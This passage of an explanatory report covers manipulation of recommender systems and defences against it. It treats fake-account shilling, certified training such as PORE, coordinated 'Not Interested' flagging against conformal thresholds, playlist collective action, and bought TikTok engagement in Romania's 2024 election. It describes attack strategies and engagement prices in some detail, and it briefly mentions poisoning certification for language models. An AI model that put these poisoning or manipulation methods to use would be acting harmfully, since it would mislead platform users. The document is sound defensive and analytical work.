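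The bound holds however few of the raters are honest, but the attacker must have no more than n accounts, and the proof makes some mild technical assumptions about the attack. The bound counts only the immediate effect of each rating, which the system can measure only on items the target later rates. It applies to each target separately, so the same thousand accounts could do damage of 1 to every user. It limits errors in predictions, not changes in rank, so if many films have nearly equal scores, a small shift in a prediction can move one of them up a long way.

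An honest newcomer starts with the same tiny allowance as a fake account. Suppose each of a newcomer's ratings would move a prediction from 0.50 to 0.90, and the target likes all the films. At first, each rating raises the newcomer's reputation by about 40 per cent. The reputation passes 0.10 after 14 ratings, and the newcomer reaches full influence after 22. If the platform protects against a million fake accounts instead of a thousand, full influence takes 43 ratings. Resnick and Sami prove a general version of this result: the total information the system discards from an honest rater, across all the rater's items, is at most of order log(n/c).

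The twenty-two ratings count only if the target later rates the same items. In the MovieLens-100K film data, the average user rated 106 of 1,682 films. Two such users who picked films at random would have about seven in common, and the target would have rated about half of those first. Real users overlap more because they watch the same popular films, but many honest raters would still never reach full influence over a particular target. Pooling the evidence from several targets would help, but Resnick and Sami leave open how to do so safely.

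### Why cheap accounts force the trade-off

Resnick and Sami prove that this loss is unavoidable. In the worst case, any (n, c)-robust system must discard information of order log(n/c) from every genuine rater. The proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. If each guess has an even chance of matching the target's opinion, about one in a thousand such accounts will get its first ten ratings right. A system that gives influence to any account after ten correct ratings would give it to that one. Among a million fake accounts, about one will get its first 20 right, so a system facing that many has to wait longer before giving any account influence.

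If an attacker can open unlimited accounts, some will pass any test, so a robust system would have to ignore all its users. A platform can make accounts harder to open, for example by asking for a credit card number. But Van Roy and Yan (2009) point out in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* that on a service without payments, such as YouTube, this requirement would intrude on privacy and drive people away.

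### An attacker who earns reputation first

Suppose a fake account behaves like the honest newcomer for 14 ratings and builds a reputation of 0.108. It then gives a bad product five stars, and the cap lets it move the prediction from 0.50 to 0.543. It can keep promoting bad products until its reputation runs out, doing up to 0.108 of damage. But its honest ratings have already reduced the target's error by 0.107, so the net damage is at most the starting allowance of 0.001.

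The limit therefore holds, but it lets slightly better predictions for 14 films offset bad recommendations later. A buyer who loses money on a fraudulent product would probably not accept that trade, and a seller who profits from the fraud may find it well worth submitting 14 honest ratings. Earning reputation does take some knowledge, however. Praising famous films is not enough, because if the system already predicts 0.95 for a film, even a perfect correction reduces the squared error by only 0.0025.

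A more serious weakness is that raters lose no reputation for the delayed effects of their ratings. Suppose fake accounts rate two unrelated books alike, so the recommender treats the books as appealing to the same readers. When an honest reader later praises the first book, the system wrongly raises its prediction for the second. Because the honest reader's rating triggered the change, the honest reader loses reputation and the fake accounts do not. Resnick and Sami acknowledge that their method does not prevent such attacks. They consider these attacks a greater threat in recommenders than in markets because an attacker can predict how a well-known algorithm will respond.

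### Algorithms that learn to discount false data

Some algorithms limit manipulation without keeping a reputation for each rater. Van Roy and Yan compared nearest-neighbour methods, which predict a user's ratings from those of similar users, with a class they call linear. A linear algorithm trained on two sets of records together produces the weighted average of the models it would learn from each set alone. When a fraction r of the records is fake, the model therefore combines an honest part with weight 1 − r and a fake part with weight r. As a new user rates products, the part that fits those ratings less well loses weight.

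For any linear algorithm, the average distortion over the first n products a user rates is at most

(1/n) × ln(1/(1 − r)).

Distortion here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, the typical (root-mean-square) shift in predictions is at most the square root of half the distortion bound. With 10 per cent fake records and 22 rated products, the shift is at most 0.049. The bound holds even if the manipulators cooperate and know every honest rating. A looser bound holds for asymptotically linear algorithms, which behave increasingly like linear ones as the data grow.

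Nearest-neighbour methods have no such protection. Van Roy and Yan construct a case in which all honest users agree and every honest record has a fake twin, which copies its ratings and fills the gaps with wrong ones. Twins remain among a new user's nearest neighbours however many products the user rates. For every second product, a third of the neighbours are wrong, and a prediction that should be 1 comes out as 2/3. The typical shift stays at about 0.24. When half the records are fake, as here, the bound for a linear algorithm falls to 0.09 after 40 ratings.

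Van Roy and Yan also tested three algorithms on 4,000 Netflix users' ratings of 500 films, adding between 444 and 4,000 fake users who promoted half of the films. The distortion of the nearest-neighbour method far exceeded the bound, while a linear and an asymptotically linear method stayed below it. These two more robust methods were also more accurate for users with long rating histories. None of the three was tuned to compete with the best systems of the time.

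Patient attackers can exploit this bound too, because it limits only an average. Suppose fake accounts make up 10 per cent of the data, copy honest users on 21 products and differ on the 22nd. They still have full weight at that point, so a prediction that should be 1.00 becomes 0.90. Van Roy and Yan say that their results do not protect any individual product, but a seller running a push attack cares about a particular product. Their proofs also do not cover the neural networks that many platforms now use.

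### Certified training

Certified training produces a guarantee for each user's list. In *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the guarantee is that if an attacker adds at most e fake users, at least r of the N items recommended to this user will stay on the list, whatever ratings those fake users give.

PORE trains many recommenders, each on its own random sample of users, and combines their votes to decide what to recommend. If there are few fake users, many samples contain none of them, and an attacker cannot affect the votes of models trained on those samples. PORE computes its robustness certificate by assuming the worst case for all the other votes.

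MovieLens-100K has 943 users, and in the main tests each model learned from 200 of them and cast one vote per user. Suppose every clean model, meaning one trained without fake users, votes for the same film. With ten fake users, about 9.5 per cent of the models that vote for a given user are clean. At worst, the attacker could split the other 90.5 per cent of the votes evenly among ten other films, giving each about 9.1 per cent, so the film stays in the top ten. With 11 fake users, the clean share falls to 7.5 per cent and the ten other films can overtake it. Even when all the clean models agree, the guarantee therefore covers at most ten fake users, about 1 per cent of the number of real ones. On MovieLens-1M, which has 6,040 real users, the limit with samples of 500 is 27 fake users. The SharpAP attack used 60 on a version of that dataset.

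Smaller samples extend the guarantee to more fake users, but each model trains on less data. Without an attack, PORE lost little accuracy at the sample sizes Jia and colleagues tested, compared with a single model trained on all the data. On MovieLens-1M, the share of correct films in the top ten fell from 27.0 to 26.3 per cent for one algorithm and rose from 32.4 to 36.3 per cent for another.

This required much more computation. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 models for each of the two smaller datasets and 1,000 for MovieLens-10M. A platform like TikTok, which updates its model every few minutes, could hardly repeat that each time. The calculation also has to start from clean data, which a live platform may not have.

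PORE's certificate does not rule out promotion either. Even if nine of a user's ten recommendations are certain to stay, the attacker's product can take the tenth. Jia and colleagues leave a guarantee against such targeted attacks to future work. *Node-aware Bi-smoothing* (2023) extends PORE's type of certificate to recommenders that learn from a graph of users and items.

### Guarantees for newer models

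Recent research has made certificates stronger and extended them to other kinds of model, though mostly outside recommendation. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies voting systems in which each model learns from a separate part of the data. By using knowledge of how the individual models learn, it proves much stronger guarantees for systems with only a few models, which could reduce the computation needed. But the guarantees cover attackers who change the labels on existing records, not those who add fake users.

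Other methods limit the training process itself instead of relying on votes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) considers attackers who can inject arbitrary records, as fake users do, and suggests combining these limits with voting. An earlier paper, *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), notes that voting methods work for larger models than those it certifies.

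For language models, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) calculates how many training examples an attacker would have to poison to make a model produce a particular harmful phrase. A recommender would need a similar guarantee against the promotion of a particular product. The method requires a lot of computation, and a version that reduces it by training only part of the model gives weaker guarantees. For recommenders built on language models, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* describes most robustness research as empirical and lists provable guarantees as a future direction. None of these certificates covers fake users on a recommender as large as a major platform's.

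A narrower guarantee already exists for new videos. Nobody has watched them yet, so a recommender has to rank them by their content, and creators can easily change the cover and title. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Covers and Titles* that such changes could raise a video by 32 percentile points in the rankings for users with unrelated interests. Even random words could produce 25.7 points of that gain.

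Their defence scores a new video mainly from its frames, with any text masked, and sets a fixed limit on how far the cover and title can move the score. It cut the gain from manipulation by 81 per cent. It also helped honest newcomers by raising the share of relevant new videos in the top 100 from 11.3 to 17.0 per cent. Accuracy for new and established videos together stayed within 4 per cent of the undefended system's.

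Other defences harmed honest creators more. When a creator repeated the video's title on its cover, the undefended model lowered the video's rank by about 10 percentile points. Training that penalised any rise in score after an edit lowered the rank by up to 40 points, because the model had learned to score edited videos lower in general. The fixed limit avoids this problem, but Wang and colleagues assume that creators cannot forge views or control other accounts.

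## Coordinated use of the "Not Interested" button: an experiment on Kuaishou data

The Influence Limiter and PORE guarantee that fake accounts can do only limited damage. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a guaranteed limit on how much unwanted content people see, using a "Not Interested" button. This section looks at what happens to everyone else when a group of real users agrees to press that button strategically, and leaves aside whether it works for the person who presses it.

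### One threshold for everyone

A risk-controlling recommender adds a filter to an existing system. A model gives each item a risk score r between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the user is to flag the item by pressing "Not Interested". The filter keeps the item only if 1 − r is at least λ, a threshold shared by all users. At λ = 0.7, the filter keeps items with risk scores of 0.05 and 0.20 and removes an item with a score of 0.60. At λ = 0.9, it keeps only the first. A strict filter can leave too few items for a full list, so the system fills the gaps with videos the user has already watched without flagging.

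The platform sets a target α for the average share of unwanted items in a list. It then needs a calibration set, which consists of records from Q users that it did not use for training. For each possible threshold, it calculates R̂(λ), the average share of items in these users' lists that they flagged. It uses the lowest λ that satisfies

Q/(Q + 1) × R̂(λ) + 1/(Q + 1) ≤ α.

This rule comes from conformal risk control, a general method for keeping a model's expected error below a chosen level. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that it works for any model. If the platform already knew what a new user would flag, it could choose the lowest threshold at which the average share over all Q + 1 users is at most α. If the new user was equally likely to be any of the Q + 1, the expected share for that user is also at most α. Because the platform doesn't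 know the new user's flags, the rule assumes the worst case, in which the user flags the whole list, and this adds the term 1/(Q + 1). The assumption can only raise the threshold, which never increases the risk.

The proof therefore holds only if new users resemble the calibration users and the risk never rises with the threshold. Refilling lists with old videos can break the second condition, because people sometimes flag a video only when they see it again. When De Toni and colleagues reused old videos without checking how long the user had watched them, the system missed its target. It met the target again when they reused only videos the user had watched for at least a moment the first time. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps, which could allow guarantees even when the risk sometimes rises.

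### How forty users can use up the allowance

In a second paper, De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026), in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, asked what happens if K of the Q calibration users coordinate their flags. Let r_adv be the average share of their own lists that these K users flag at the chosen threshold. Theorem 1 states that for everyone else

expected share of unwanted items ≤ max{0, α − K/(Q + 1) × r_adv}.

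Suppose there are 4,000 calibration users and the target is 2 per cent. Multiplying the calibration rule by 4,001 shows that the flagged shares of all 4,000 users may add up to at most 0.02 × 4,001 − 1, or about 79. If 40 users flag everything they see, each of them adds 1 to the total at any threshold. That leaves 39 for the other 3,960 users. By the theorem, the limit for ordinary users falls to 0.02 − 40/4,001, which is about 1 per cent. (The proof averages ordinary users' flags over all 4,000 users instead of 3,960. Correcting this would raise the limit only to 1.01 per cent.)

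The attack therefore makes the guarantee stricter. Any harm comes from what the filter removes to meet the stricter limit, and with a 2 per cent target there may be no harm. If ordinary users flag 0.1 per cent of what they see, their shares add up to about 4, far below 39, so the threshold does not have to move.

The result changes completely if the platform sets a tighter target, such as cutting that 0.1 per cent by a quarter, to 0.075 per cent. The shares can then add up to at most 0.00075 × 4,001 − 1, or about 2. If the 40 users flag a tenth of their lists, they contribute 4, as much as all the other users together. To meet its target, the system must filter out at least half of the items that the 40 flagged. If those items have very low risk scores, the system will filter out almost everything else first.

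### The experiment

KuaiRand is a public dataset from Kuaishou, a short-video platform with over 300 million daily users. It covers 27,000 people who watched about 32 million videos in one month of 2022. De Toni and colleagues found in 2025 that about 29 per cent of these people had given negative feedback on at least one video. Of those, 60 per cent flagged fewer than one in every 1,000 videos they saw. Flagging took several taps, so many people probably skipped what they disliked instead. Because flags are so rare, a small group that flags often can easily stand out.

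For the 2026 experiment, De Toni and colleagues kept the recommender from the first study. They randomly chose between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the calibration users (about 4 to 40 people) and had them flag videos according to one of five strategies. They then recalculated the threshold without retraining the recommender.

| Strategy | What the group flags | What its members need to know |
|---|---|---|
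| LowRisk | Videos with the lowest predicted risk | The platform's internal risk scores |
| Likes | Videos with the most likes | Public like counts |
| TopRanker | Videos placed highest in the feed | Their position in the feed |
| Tag | Every video in one category | Category labels |
| Random | Randomly chosen videos | Nothing |

With every strategy except Tag, members flagged 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of the videos they saw. The researchers assumed that a platform would notice and remove people who flagged many more.

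A flagged video stops counting once the filter removes it, so the group does best by flagging videos that remain at a high threshold, which are the ones LowRisk picks. Likes and TopRanker produced about a tenth of LowRisk's measured risk from the same number of flags and did little better than Random. Videos near the top of a feed do not necessarily have low risk scores, and the number of likes did not predict those scores well either. Tag came close to LowRisk but took roughly a hundred times as many flags.

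The main tests aimed for a 25 per cent cut in unwanted content. Coordination by 1 per cent of users lowered the nDCG of everyone else's recommendations by up to 20 per cent. When 0.2 per cent of users (about eight people) flagged a tenth of their videos, nDCG fell by about 10 per cent and recall by 60 per cent under LowRisk. Under Likes, nDCG fell by about 2 per cent and recall by 10 per cent. The strategies that used no inside knowledge had little effect until participating users flagged about a tenth of what they saw.

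The paper's charts show a "reduction" score, which is the drop in nDCG or recall divided by the group's share of users. A score of 1 means, for example, that a group of 1 per cent of users lowered the measure by 0.01. Four users who flagged 0.1 per cent of their videos reached a reduction of 5 in nDCG, which is a drop of only 0.005. The calculation does not divide by the original nDCG, so the "20 per cent" appears to mean a drop of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss relative to the starting value would then be larger, for example 40 per cent if nDCG started at 0.50.

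Much of the loss came from repetition. As the filter removed more videos, the system replaced them with ones the user had already seen. Under LowRisk, these repeats made up as much as 80 per cent of recommendations, or 16 in a list of 20. These users still saw less unwanted content, as the theorem predicts.

The worst case is hard to reproduce outside the laboratory, because users cannot see a platform's risk scores. De Toni and colleagues point out that attackers might estimate them, since other researchers have copied recommenders by querying them. The size of the group needed is another obstacle, as one per cent of Kuaishou's daily users would be about three million people. Calibrating on a small sample would not make the attack easier, because a random sample would on average contain the same share of group members. The experiment also used simulated flags on old data, so it cannot show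 how real users would react to a feed full of repeats.

### Why flagging did not silence a category

A group may want to suppress a particular creator or topic rather than worsen everyone's recommendations. To test whether this works, De Toni and colleagues had one group flag every video in a common category, which made up about 10 per cent of what its members saw. A second group flagged the same number of videos at random. The category's share of other users' recommendations was practically the same with either group, whether the groups made up 0.1, 0.5 or 1 per cent of users.

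This happens because the calibration rule counts how many items people flag, not which ones, so any flag pushes the shared threshold in the same direction. The threshold then removes items according to their risk scores, which the flags in the experiment did not change. The experiment shows that a group cannot suppress a category through the threshold alone, but not what would happen if the platform retrained the risk model on the group's flags. That model learns from past flags, so retraining might raise the category's risk scores.

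Some categories can lose more exposure than others even when nobody coordinates. Users flagged two categories of video at about the same rate, roughly 0.2 per cent, but the model gave them different risk scores. When the system aimed to halve unwanted content, one category kept most of its exposure and the other lost nearly 30 per cent. Both categories had average scores of about 0.6, far above the actual flagging rate. The guarantee holds even with scores this inaccurate, but the filter then removes many harmless videos.

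### A threshold for each user

De Toni and colleagues also tested a remedy that calibrates a separate threshold for each person, using only that person's records. With personal thresholds, forty people who flag strategically change only their own feeds. Under the LowRisk attack, personal thresholds raised nDCG by up to 0.3 and recall by up to 0.4 compared with the shared threshold, and almost eliminated repeated videos. The system had to replace only about 1.5 of the 20 items in an average list.

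Only part of this improvement comes from blocking the attack. Most people flag very little, so they need little filtering, and a shared threshold can be too strict for them even without an attack. In 2025, De Toni and colleagues found that people who flagged at least one video in 1,000 raised the threshold for everyone, though they had no plan to influence anyone. Some people may also press the button because they are tired of repeats. With a shared threshold, their flags would lead to more repeats, which could lead to more flags.

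Personal thresholds need a lot of data. The term 1/(Q + 1) alone must not exceed the target, so a 2 per cent target requires at least 49 records from the user and a 0.075 per cent target requires 1,333. The people in the 2025 analysis watched a median of 4,623 videos in the month, but a new user has no records. De Toni and colleagues suggest that newcomers could start with a default threshold or with that of friends or similar users. Borrowing a threshold from other users would again let other people's flags affect the newcomer.

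Old records can also mislead. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend awaits test results. Once reassuring results arrive, that history no longer reflects what the person wants. A personal threshold assumes that past flags are a fair guide to future ones.

Another option is to keep a shared threshold but make it harder to move. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) mentions EnCP, which defends conformal methods by dividing the data into parts and taking a vote, similar to PORE's approach. Such a vote might stop a few users from moving the threshold far, but it would have to limit too much caution as well as too much risk.

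### Fans who reorder their playlists

Other groups coordinate to get something recommended more often. This is a form of algorithmic collective action, in which people agree to change the data they supply so that a learning system treats them, or something they care about, more favourably. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied a strategy in which fans each add one song by a little-known artist to a playlist they already own. They took a million Spotify playlists, altered some of them in this way, and used the full set to train a model that the music service Deezer had deployed for its customers.

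Whether the model recommended the song depended on where fans placed it in their playlists. In one strategy, fans place it directly after the rarest song in their playlist. The training data contains few examples of what follows a rare song, so a single insertion can outweigh them. The obscure item in the shop example was easy to promote for the same reason. When fans altered about 200 playlists, or 0.02 per cent, the model recommended the song for 0.46 per cent of test playlists, about 23 times the share that fans had altered. When fans put the song in random positions, the model did not recommend it at all. In the best result, with slightly more altered playlists, the song received about 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often.

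A second strategy places the song just before a popular one, which links it to a large cluster of similar playlists. It only began to work once a group controlled about 0.1 per cent of playlists, but larger groups did better with it than with the first strategy. Fans could organise it by counting the songs in their own playlists. To find rare songs, they would need wider statistics, but with public play counts from Spotify's website, a group controlling 1 per cent of playlists achieved over 85 per cent of the effect it would have had with full information.

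The harm to others was small. Even when the group controlled more than 3 per cent of playlists, the song replaced a relevant one in fewer than 15 per cent of the cases where the model recommended it. The losses were spread across artists at all levels of popularity. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner warn, however, that stars could use the same method to become even more dominant, as could one person who controls many playlists.

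Coordination is not always so effective, and its effect depends more on how the system turns activity into recommendations than on the size of the group. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated a recommender that repeatedly retrained on coordinated activity and on other users' responses to it. With a graph-based model and film data, the coordinated profiles gained almost nothing at injection rates of up to 15 per cent. At 25 per cent, the promoted film took up about 3.5 per cent of other users' recommendation slots. A different simulated campaign, which promoted 40 items on a system that ranked music by popularity, gained 47 percentage points.

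### Helping people with unusual tastes

*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) surveyed 100 platform users and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. On TikTok, for example, readers have organised to promote books by marginalised authors. The paper uses game theory to work out when such campaigns help.

The recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in the ratings, because it cannot learn every detail. Suppose 100 people rate only book A and four others rate only book B, all giving five stars. The strength of each pattern is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 50 for A and 10 for B. If the system drops patterns weaker than 15, it learns nothing about B and recommends A to everyone.

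Now 36 of A's readers agree to give B three stars, although they have no interest in it. This raises the strength of the second pattern from 10 to about 17, so the system keeps it. The system then recommends B to its four fans and still recommends A to A's readers, because they rated A higher. If the 36 had given B five stars, the system could not have determined which book they preferred. The paper derives general conditions under which such coordination gives some people better recommendations and nobody worse ones.

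The platform can gain too, because it now serves more people well if it values accurate recommendations, and the 36 readers interact with an extra book if it values engagement. The gain in engagement follows almost directly from counting every rating as a benefit, and it would not hold for a platform that cares whether ratings are sincere.

The main version of the model assumes demanding conditions: the two groups have no tastes in common, and the fans of B like only B. A test on data from the book site Goodreads relaxed these assumptions but used a huge group, 80 per cent of the readers of popular books. This group promoted ten little-known authors to a recommender built on a language model. For one author, the share of interested readers who received the right recommendation rose from 10 to 100 per cent, but there were only 21 interested readers. Overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2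 per cent. However, the recommender only had to pick two books out of four for each person, so the test gives little evidence of how often it would recommend these books to people who did not want them if it had a full-size catalogue.

### Manipulation or legitimate voice

Real campaigns often fall between these examples. De Toni and colleagues cite fans of the Brazilian singer Anitta who coordinated to push a song up Spotify's global chart, and players who gave games bad reviews on the game store Steam to protest a company's policies. Supporters may see such a campaign as free expression, while a rival artist or a game's developer may see it as an attack.

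Payment is a clearer dividing line between real and fabricated signals than sincerity. A paid signal reflects what the buyer wants, not what the user wants, so it is fabricated even if a real person sends it. According to research that De Toni and colleagues cite, engagement from 100 real users costs about $0.80 to $3. A sincerity test works for fans who add a song they love, but the 36 readers who rated a book they did not care about would fail it, even though they helped four others and harmed no one. People who sincerely flag a great deal would pass, even if they made everyone's feed more repetitive.

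For unpaid groups, the effect on people outside the group is a better test of manipulation than the group's sincerity. By that test, the strategic flagging on Kuaishou is manipulation, because ordinary users lose most of what is new in their feeds and get nothing they asked for. The playlist campaign is much easier to defend, at least while few groups run one. Recommendation slots are limited, so if every fan club ran a campaign, the best-organised clubs would get the slots, and they might not be fans of neglected artists. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) is part of newer research on several groups acting at once.

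A platform cannot infer these motives from its logs, so any limit it sets will affect both good and bad campaigns. A cap on each account's influence would weaken the fans as well as the attackers. Personal thresholds would stop strategic flagging from spoiling other people's feeds, but they would also stop users from working together to have harmful videos filtered for everyone. Newer controls do not replace that collective influence. Since October 2026, for example, Facebook has let people describe in their own words what they want to see, and Trattner reports that it combines these instructions with its existing signals. This gives users more say over their own feeds, but no way to argue openly about what the system should show to others.

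## Bought engagement on live platforms: Romania's 2024 election and the App Store

Companies openly sell likes, comments, followers and reviews, which act as fabricated signals on platforms that rank items partly by engagement. Laboratory experiments with shilling attacks show that such signals can change recommendations, but their effect on a live platform is much harder to establish because outsiders rarely see the signals or the ranking. The best-known case is Romania's 2024 presidential election.

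### The election and its annulment

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9 per cent of the vote. A poll taken between 15 and 20 November had put him at 6.2 per cent. On 6 December the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the result. The court relied partly on declassified intelligence findings that Russian influence operations had promoted Georgescu on social media (Albert, 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*).

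*Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) gives the fullest account of the campaign. According to the intelligence services, a large network of fake TikTok accounts liked, shared and commented on posts about Georgescu. Real supporters coordinated on Telegram and Discord, and paid influencers spread the content further. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that the intelligence services called the campaign "highly organized" and "guerrilla" and said its accounts posted identical messages. Nobody had proved Russian involvement by May 2025, when Romania elected Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, as president in a new election that excluded Georgescu.

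TikTok later reported that in December 2024 it had deleted a network of 27,217 accounts that promoted Georgescu and the AUR party. Its operators ran the network through a fake-engagement provider, a company that sells activity from inauthentic accounts. The network "relied more on posting comments than videos".

### The market for fake engagement

Buying engagement takes little money or skill. Šlerka's newsroom, the Czech site Investigace.cz, tried the website of Social Freak, a company that Romanian prosecutors say played a role in the campaign. It paid less than three euros for a thousand likes on a cat video, which arrived within ten minutes. In bulk, 100,000 followers cost just over €1,700 and 100,000 likes cost €236, or about 24 cents per 100 likes, well below the price of engagement from real users.

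In November 2024, Georgescu's TikTok account grew from about 20,000 followers to more than 540,000. At Social Freak's bulk price, anyone could have bought that many followers for about €9,000. This doesn't show that he bought any, but it makes a follower count poor evidence of support.

The trade is also large. TikTok says that from September to December 2024 it blocked or removed at least 63.8 million fake likes and 31.1 million fake follow requests in Romania, and deleted 13.3 million fake followers. These totals do not show how much of the activity concerned the election. They also combine activity that TikTok blocked immediately with activity it removed later, and only the activity removed later had time to influence a ranking.

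### What Articles 34 and 35 require

The European Commission is investigating TikTok under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms. Article 34 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks that arise from the design or use of their services, including risks to elections and public debate. The assessment must cover the recommender system and analyse how deliberate manipulation, such as fake accounts or automated use, affects these risks. It must also take account of regional and linguistic conditions. Article 35 requires the platforms to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include testing and changing the recommender.

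These are duties of care, and they don't make a platform liable for every successful manipulation. TikTok could also have broken them even if the fake comments had no effect on what it recommended. Nobody has yet settled how much care is enough. Albert reports that TikTok's auditor, KPMG, declined to give an opinion on the company's 2024 risk assessment because KPMG did not know what criteria the Commission was applying in its open cases against TikTok.

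The Commission moved quickly at first, asking TikTok for information on 29 November 2024, ordering it to retain data on 5 December and opening formal proceedings on 17 December. The proceedings cover manipulation of the recommender and TikTok's handling of political advertising and paid political content. According to Lupu's *Eșecul prevenției online în 2024* (2026), Slovakia, Luxembourg and other countries arranged meetings with the platforms before their 2024 elections, while Romania's first meeting took place five days after the vote. The Romanian regulator replies that the DSA does not oblige a country to hold one.

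Almost two years later, the case was still open. In September 2026 Nathalie Loiseau, the chair of a European Parliament committee, called on the Commission to publish its results, according to Digi24's *Bruxelles-ul, îndemnat să publice ancheta privind anularea alegerilor* (2026). On 8 October the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission was requesting a large amount of information from TikTok and could also use evidence from other European elections. Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*, noted the next day that the Commission had neither found TikTok at fault nor decided on a penalty. A fine could reach 6 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, but the proceedings have no deadline, as Fortune (2024) reported when they opened. The Commission's November 2026 finding on repeated harmful content in TikTok's feed belongs to a separate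 case.

### Evidence that the engagement was fake

Public debate about Romania often merges three claims: that fake engagement existed, that it changed what TikTok recommended, and that it changed votes. The evidence that fake engagement existed is strong. TikTok had little reason to exaggerate the number of fake accounts on its service, and it named the party and candidate they promoted.

Romanian prosecutors give a similar account but different figures. They say one network of more than 20,000 accounts posted over 2.1 million comments supporting Georgescu, and another 25,000 accounts became highly active two weeks before the vote. According to leaked documents, computers with Turkish IP addresses controlled the first network, and its operators registered the accounts with automatically generated email addresses. It is unclear how many of these accounts are among the 27,217 that TikTok deleted.

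Who paid is less certain. Prosecutors accuse the businessman Bogdan Peșchir of helping to finance the campaign and have charged him with bribing voters. By May 2025 they had also charged Georgescu, but not over the TikTok campaign.

### Whether it changed the feed

TikTok's feed showed a great deal of content about Georgescu. In an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness, the "For You" feed gave him far more prominence than his rival Elena Lasconi. In a Survation poll of Romanian TikTok users aged 18 to 35, 73 per cent said they had seen content about him often or very often, whether or not they followed him.

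Neither result shows why the recommender favoured Georgescu. It would also have done so if genuine users had watched his videos to the end, and Albert says it is an open question how much of the difference came from manipulation. The thousand extra likes bought for the cat video show that the seller delivered, but not that TikTok then recommended the video to more people.

The fake accounts may have had little effect. The 27,217 accounts had 70,800 followers in total, fewer than three each on average, so few people would have seen their posts by following them. Their comments could have helped other people's videos if TikTok's ranking counted comments. But if the ranking relied on what similar users watched, accounts that did little except praise one politician may have resembled too few genuine users to influence what those users saw. In the laboratory, the same fake ratings could work against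 one algorithm but not another.

Several other explanations fit the same rise in visibility:

- **Paid influencers.** About 130 influencers with a combined eight million followers took part in a campaign that a PR agency had commissioned for the Liberal party, PNL. Someone changed its hashtags, and hundreds of comments promoting Georgescu appeared under the posts. Another agency offered influencers €1,000 to share a video that promoted him. Their followers' views would have been genuine signals, even though the posts were paid for.
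- **Advertising elsewhere.** Albert cites an investigation by the organisation CheckFirst into coordinated campaigns that targeted Romanians on Meta's platforms and broke the company's advertising rules. People who saw such advertisements may have gone on to look for Georgescu on TikTok.
- **Organised volunteers.** Telegram channels sent supporters videos with instructions to personalise them before posting, which helped them get past filters for repetitive content. Likes and views from these supporters would be coordinated signals, not fabricated ones.
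- **Genuine support.** In a 2024 survey, up to 90 per cent of young Romanians called politicians dishonest, and 67 per cent were considering leaving the country. An outsider who attacked the political system could expect an audience.

The growth figures do not show whether bots, influencers or real curiosity drove the rise in engagement with Georgescu's account. Likes rose by 1,496 per cent in November, although he posted 29 per cent fewer videos than in October. However, the month includes the week after his victory, when many people must have looked him up. His main hashtags gained another 1.7 billion views between 6 December and late January, after the court had annulled the vote. The views from the week beginning 18 November, which ended on election day, are more useful. His videos gained 52 million views that week, compared with 98 million in about the previous two and a half months,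 but any of the three explanations could have caused that jump.

TikTok's records could answer the question. For each video, investigators would need to know when every like, comment and view arrived, which came from accounts that TikTok later judged fake, and when TikTok stopped counting those signals. They would also need to know how many times the feed recommended the video each hour, the scores behind those recommendations and the version of the ranking model in use.

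They could then recalculate the scores without the fake signals. If TikTok recommended a video a million times and the recalculation gives 950,000, the fake signals would have directly caused 50,000 recommendations. The full effect could be larger, because some of the people who saw those 50,000 recommendations would have liked the video and so caused more. To estimate that part, they would have to simulate the feedback loop or compare the video with similar ones that received no fake engagement. They could also tell from the records if TikTok had blocked nearly all the fake signals on arrival or gave comments almost no weight.

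### Whether it changed votes

The evidence about votes is weaker still. Georgescu's jump from 6.2 per cent in a poll to 22.9 per cent of the vote could reflect a late surge, a poll that missed his supporters, or both. Survation found that he was the most popular candidate among the 18-to-35-year-olds in its sample who had voted. But people who already liked him would also have watched more of his videos.

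Bought engagement could affect votes without changing what the feed recommends. A person who opens a video and finds hundreds of admiring comments may conclude that the candidate is popular, however the video reached them. It is also possible that feeds full of videos about Georgescu changed few minds. Šlerka thinks Georgescu succeeded mainly because he appealed to dissatisfied young Romanians at home and abroad.

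The court annulled the vote because irregularities had distorted the fairness of the campaign and the candidates' equal opportunities. It did not need to determine how the fake accounts had affected TikTok's algorithm or the vote, and it did not examine this. The Commission may not need to prove an effect either, since failing to assess or reduce the risk would be enough for a breach.

### When fake one-star reviews helped an app

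The effect of manipulation has been measured for the App Store, but not for Romania. In *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, Gu, Cao and Fang (2026) studied 40,570 apps that appeared at least once among the top 1,500 in Apple's Chinese store between November 2018 and October 2019. The apps had 58 million reviews, of which Apple later removed about 10 per cent. With the help of a large language model, the researchers classified 86 per cent of the removed reviews, or roughly five million, as manipulated. They compared the number of manipulated reviews an app received with its later position in the charts, which they used as a measure of sales.

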